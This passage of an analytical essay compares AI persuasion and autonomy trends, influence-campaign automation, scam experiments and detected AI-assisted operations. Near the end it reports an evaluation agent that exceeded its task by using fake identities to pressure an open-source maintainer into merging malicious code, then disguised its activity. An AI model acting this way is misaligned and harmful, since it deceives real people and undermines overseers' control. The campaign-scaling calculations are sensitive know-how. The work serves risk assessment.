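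The growth rates are more surprising, because they are similar on this scale. Persuasion gains 1.1 to 1.5 points a year, which is 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations between persuaders. Time horizons grow 3.6-fold to tenfold a year, which is 1.6 to 3.0 standard deviations between workers. Much of the contrast between almost flat growth in points and exponential growth in hours therefore comes from the units. Both standard deviations are rough, so this doesn't show that the two abilities are growing equally fast.

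*The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether horizons describe differences between people. Its author doesn't see how a longer time horizon would explain why Isaac Newton or James Watt was unusually productive. If that is right, the standard deviations for autonomy mainly measure how quickly people work, while those for persuasion measure how well they do the job.

A human debater on the basic pay of £30 an hour costs £7 for a 14-minute conversation. AI wrote about 1,760 words per conversation, which would cost roughly six cents at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, plus a little for processing the earlier messages. But if a campaign also has to pay its listeners £12 an hour, each conversation costs another £2.80, whether the persuader is a human or an AI. Switching to AI then cuts the total only to about a third, from £9.80 to about £2.90.

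The figure for agents is the largest budget at which an agent matched people in METR's NanoGPT comparison. Persuasion is ahead on these figures, but the tasks were not equally hard. The agents had to beat a record that volunteers had been improving for almost two years, while the persuaders had to persuade one stranger. Agents probably became cheaper than people at simple coding jobs much earlier, so a comparison using those jobs could put agents ahead.

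Harm is the scale most relevant to which ability becomes dangerous first, but it has the least evidence. The date for hacking is when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Persuasion has no date, but OpenAI no longer rates it, so this doesn't show that persuasion is behind.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* reports two rough thresholds that METR has suggested for autonomy, tens of hours for automating much of AI research and one month (about 167 working hours) for catastrophic harm to society. Astra's 40-hour horizon is within the first range and about two doublings short of the second threshold. At four months per doubling, horizons would reach one month in spring 2027. The same calculation can't be done for persuasion, because neither OpenAI's old persuasion levels nor Google's manipulation threshold specifies a number of points.

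### What a sound comparison would need

A sound comparison would test the same models for both abilities, including old ones as fixed reference points. But old models can be hard to retest. When METR changed its tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Models that anyone can download would make better reference points, because no company can withdraw every copy.

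Evaluators would also have to keep the tasks, policy issues and type of listener the same from year to year, adding any new ones alongside the old. For each ability, they would need a baseline from experts who know the material and earn more for succeeding. They would also have to spend the same time and money on elicitation in each test.

The results would also need a shared outcome tied to harm, such as payment fraud. Many companies already train staff with fake scam emails. With the company's and employees' consent, a model could try to persuade staff to approve a fake invoice, while an agent tried to make the same payment by breaking into a copy of the company's payment system. Both tests would measure the share of attempts that would have stolen money.

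Suppose persuasion succeeded in 4% of attempts one year and 6% the next, while agents' success rate at break-ins rose from 1% to 5%. Agents would have improved faster, but persuasion would still be the more dangerous ability. Detecting the rise from 4% to 6% would require testing about 1,900 employees each year, which a large company could do.

A third test could let one system use both abilities. For example, the system could break into an email account to learn how a manager writes, then send the invoice in the manager's name.

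## Whether influence campaigns need long-horizon agents

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort over weeks or months to change the beliefs or behaviour of many people. It takes far more steps than sending a fake invoice from a manager's account, but only some parts of it need an AI that can work alone for long. AI persuasion may therefore do harm on a large scale before autonomous capability catches up.

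### The stages of a campaign

| Stage | What one conversation covers | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Nothing | Comparing many people or groups, and changing the choice as results come in |
| Gaining access to them | Nothing, unless they already use the chatbot | Building an audience or paying for one |
| Conversing | All of it | Nothing, unless people have to come back |
| Keeping a consistent identity | The length of the chat | Remembering what each account has told each person |
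| Measuring results and adapting | The person's immediate reaction | Comparing results over weeks and changing the plan |

The persuasion experiments tested mainly the third row, because the researchers took care of the others.

A months-long influence campaign doesn't always need an agent that can plan over months. An advert can run unattended all summer, and a file can store what an account has posted. People can also take over some stages. *IO Factory* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post centrally written AI content from their own accounts. Choosing targets and adapting are the hardest stages to automate, because they require noticing that an approach is failing, working out why and trying something else.

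### Two calculations

Suppose a campaign has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For an even chance it would need to get 99.3% of steps right, and for a 90% chance, 99.9%.

The second calculation uses time horizons. One person working full time for three months puts in about 500 hours. The longest horizon METR had measured by spring 2026 was at least 16 hours, so an agent that could do the whole job would need

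log₂(500 / 16) ≈ 5 doublings

That takes 20 months at four months per doubling, until around the end of 2027, or 35 months at seven months per doubling, until early 2029. Starting from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 leaves 3.6 doublings, which gives late 2027 at the faster pace or autumn 2028 at the slower one. These dates are for a 50% success rate. Reaching an 80% rate would take another 8 to 10 months at the faster pace, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter.

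### Why both can mislead

Both calculations treat a campaign as one long chain, but much of a real campaign consists of short tasks that run in parallel. If an agent holds 1,000 separate conversations and handles each one properly 99% of the time, about 990 go well. No campaign needs all 1,000 to go well, which has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of happening.

Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

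A person can also supervise the agent, checking its work after every ten steps and having it redo any block that went wrong. If each block succeeds 90% of the time, the agent has to do about 11 blocks on average instead of ten. Regular checks also shorten the stretches the agent must manage alone. The table divides the 500 hours into equal stretches between reviews and shows how long after spring 2026 a 50% horizon would cover one stretch.

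| How often a person reviews the work | Longest stretch alone | Wait at four months per doubling | Wait at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 hours | 20 months | 35 months |
| Monthly | 167 hours | 14 months | 24 months |
| Weekly | 38 hours | 5 months | 9 months |
| Daily | 8 hours | None | None |

By this reckoning, agents could already manage with daily supervision in early 2026, and with weekly supervision by about the time Astra came out.

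The waits in the table could also be too short. METR measured its horizons mostly on software tasks. If agents' horizons for campaign work are ten times shorter, every wait grows by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace. Failures also may not be independent. A campaign can survive one failed conversation, but a platform that discovers one account may use it to find the rest of the network.

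### A week of conversation with an AI

The best evidence on keeping up an identity comes from romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning someone's trust online and then talk them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI could build that trust. Over seven days, 22 participants each chatted with two partners they believed were human. One was a person from the researchers' university with six hours' training, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

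On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy on average (P = 0.007).

A difference of six people is weak evidence that AI is better at this. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. And installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over savings.

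The agent's design is more informative than its score because it turned a week-long relationship into a series of short tasks. The researchers' scaffold gave the model a persona, an agenda for each day and summaries of the earlier days, so the model mostly had to write the next message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, could do this. The agent's identity didn't have to be perfectly consistent either. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuses.

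Real scams last for months, though, and the participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have attracted strangers or kept them interested without that agreement.

Scam gangs already divide the work into similar pieces. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to work as scammers. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the messaging that finds victims and builds trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT daily, but the researchers heard of no gang in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than AI models.

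Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to keep using people for the final stage even after AI takes over the rest, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that had automated more of the early work. The scammers, probably based in Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. A chatbot greeted people who clicked on the scam's adverts, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation, and a "mentor" then pressed them to pay. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

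### Groups of AI accounts

A scam can proceed one victim at a time, but the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would need many accounts to act together. Researchers have mostly studied this coordination in simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) models how groups of AI agents coordinate in information operations. *IO Factory* simulates a whole campaign so that researchers can trace it from stage to stage. These simulations can show how agents might coordinate, but not whether real people would notice, follow or believe them.

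Anthropic tested more directly whether a single model could run a campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the test, which used two scenarios and checked Claude Mythos Preview's work against 70 criteria. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. Working alone, it could not effectively manage a network of personas, coordinate what they published or manipulate people at scale. The version with full safety training refused from the start and completed almost nothing.

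METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more. That ability evidently does not carry over fully to running fake personas, so the dates from the second calculation are probably too early for an unsupervised agent.

### How much of real campaigns AI has run

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on campaigns they have caught using their models. Both rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 campaigns stay on one platform, Category 3 campaigns spread among several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 campaigns get into mainstream media.

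The earliest case in the table comes from Anthropic (2025). The later cases come from OpenAI's February report, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (2026), which covers Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | What AI did | What people did | Reach |
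|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire network, 2025 | Decided when more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment | Set the political aims for clients | Tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| Russian content farm, February 2026 | Wrote and translated posts | Planned campaigns and built up the main accounts | Top of Category 3 |
| Chinese police operation, February 2026 | Edited reports, and helped with monitoring, translation and content | Hundreds of staff ran thousands of accounts | Mostly little engagement |
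| Two Chinese networks, June 2026 | Wrote comments and reports, made images and helped automate routine work | Chose the topics and managed the accounts | Category 1 |
| Fake Russian institute, August 2026 | Wrote promotional posts | Built a website, largely from copied research | Bottom of Category 3 |
| Fake local newsrooms, September 2026 | Wrote and adapted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Set the aims and the storylines | Category 2 |

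The first and last campaigns were the most automated, but in both, the AI made many short decisions or wrote many short articles, and people chose the campaign's purpose. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operators of the first campaign valued persistence over going viral. Automation suits that goal well because software can keep an account active for months.

More automation did not bring a larger audience. The fake newsrooms reached fewer real people than the Russian institute, which used ChatGPT only for promotion. Two campaigns in OpenAI's February report, aimed at Argentina and at African countries, reached the bottom of Category 4 because real news websites published some of their articles, although the campaigns' own social media pages had few followers.

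The Russian content farm offers something close to an experiment. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The posts were not identical, but ChatGPT wrote them all from the same prompt, so authorship can't explain a difference of more than 2,000-fold.

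The Chinese operation shows that extra labour doesn't solve this problem either. One province claimed to have 300 operators. A unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

These cases may understate what AI can do for a campaign. Developers see only the part of a campaign that uses their own models, and they may miss the most successful campaigns entirely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that none of the influence campaigns the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026 used its most capable models.

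### The November 2026 midterms

KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that in late October, before the US midterms, a new account with few followers posted two fake videos, probably made with the help of AI, about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos about 12 hours later. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. As with the posts from the Russian content farm, the large accounts probably contributed most to the spread.

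UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* summarizes a New York Times report on Cyabra, a company that monitors social media. Cyabra examined 168,000 accounts that had discussed six races and classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated. About one in nine posts showed signs of inauthentic activity, yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If one in nine posts on X was fake and those posts got the other 0.2% of views, an average real post got about 60 times as many views as a fake one. People ran some of the fake accounts by hand, so the figures don't measure how much of the activity was automated.

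After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reported that foreign efforts appeared minimal. Three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from their own circles. Domestic advertisers openly spent far more, over $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated adverts, mostly for Republicans. The Democrats won by a landslide, although nobody knows what the result would have been without the adverts. Experts told CNA that some interference may not have been discovered yet.

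These campaigns produced plenty of content but reached few people. A long-horizon agent would help only if it could attract an audience, perhaps by running accounts long enough that people chose to follow them. No published evidence from the midterms shows an agent doing this by itself.

### The agent that pressed a software maintainer

The clearest case of an agent combining autonomy with social pressure occurred during AISI's hacking evaluation in July 2026. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, which had internet access and no filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

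In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to complete the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

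The agent chose its target, gained access, kept up several identities and adapted when it met resistance, but it failed at the part that takes place within a single conversation. In the romance-scam experiment, the AI did well at conversation, but the researchers planned the week and built the software that maintained the persona. Neither case shows an AI completing a whole campaign alone.

The maintainer was also a harder target than most people, since checking proposed code is part of the job. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The same approach might work on someone busier or more trusting, but one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often.

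A faulty prompt encouraged some of this behaviour by leading the agent to believe, in some runs, that it could not succeed without going beyond its task, but the agent also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog. If the model thought they were part of the test, the case is better evidence of what it could do than of what it would knowingly do. Almost everything known about the incident comes from AISI, which declined Scientific American's requests for an interview and plans to have METR review the case.

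### Which campaigns depend on agents

For a government that already pays hundreds of operators, agents would mainly save wages. A small group depends on AI much more, but it needs only most tasks to run without a person. If a campaign holds 10,000 ten-minute conversations a day, human persuaders would need about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. If AI handles the conversations and passes 5% of them to people, the campaign needs ten or eleven shifts. At 0.5%, it needs about one. The need for staff therefore falls gradually as models become more reliable, and a campaign can become practical long before any agent has a 500-hour horizon. Because the effects of persuasion fade, the campaign has to keep returning to the same people, which adds work, but each return is another short task.

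Influence campaigns depend most on long-horizon agents when the steps can't be split up and one mistake can end the attempt, as when someone spends months gaining a particular official's confidence. The 37% calculation applies almost unchanged to that kind of campaign.

Even then, a skilled person could make the plan and use AI only to write the messages. An AI system acting without anyone's instructions, like the one that approached the maintainer, would have to do all the planning itself or first persuade someone to help.
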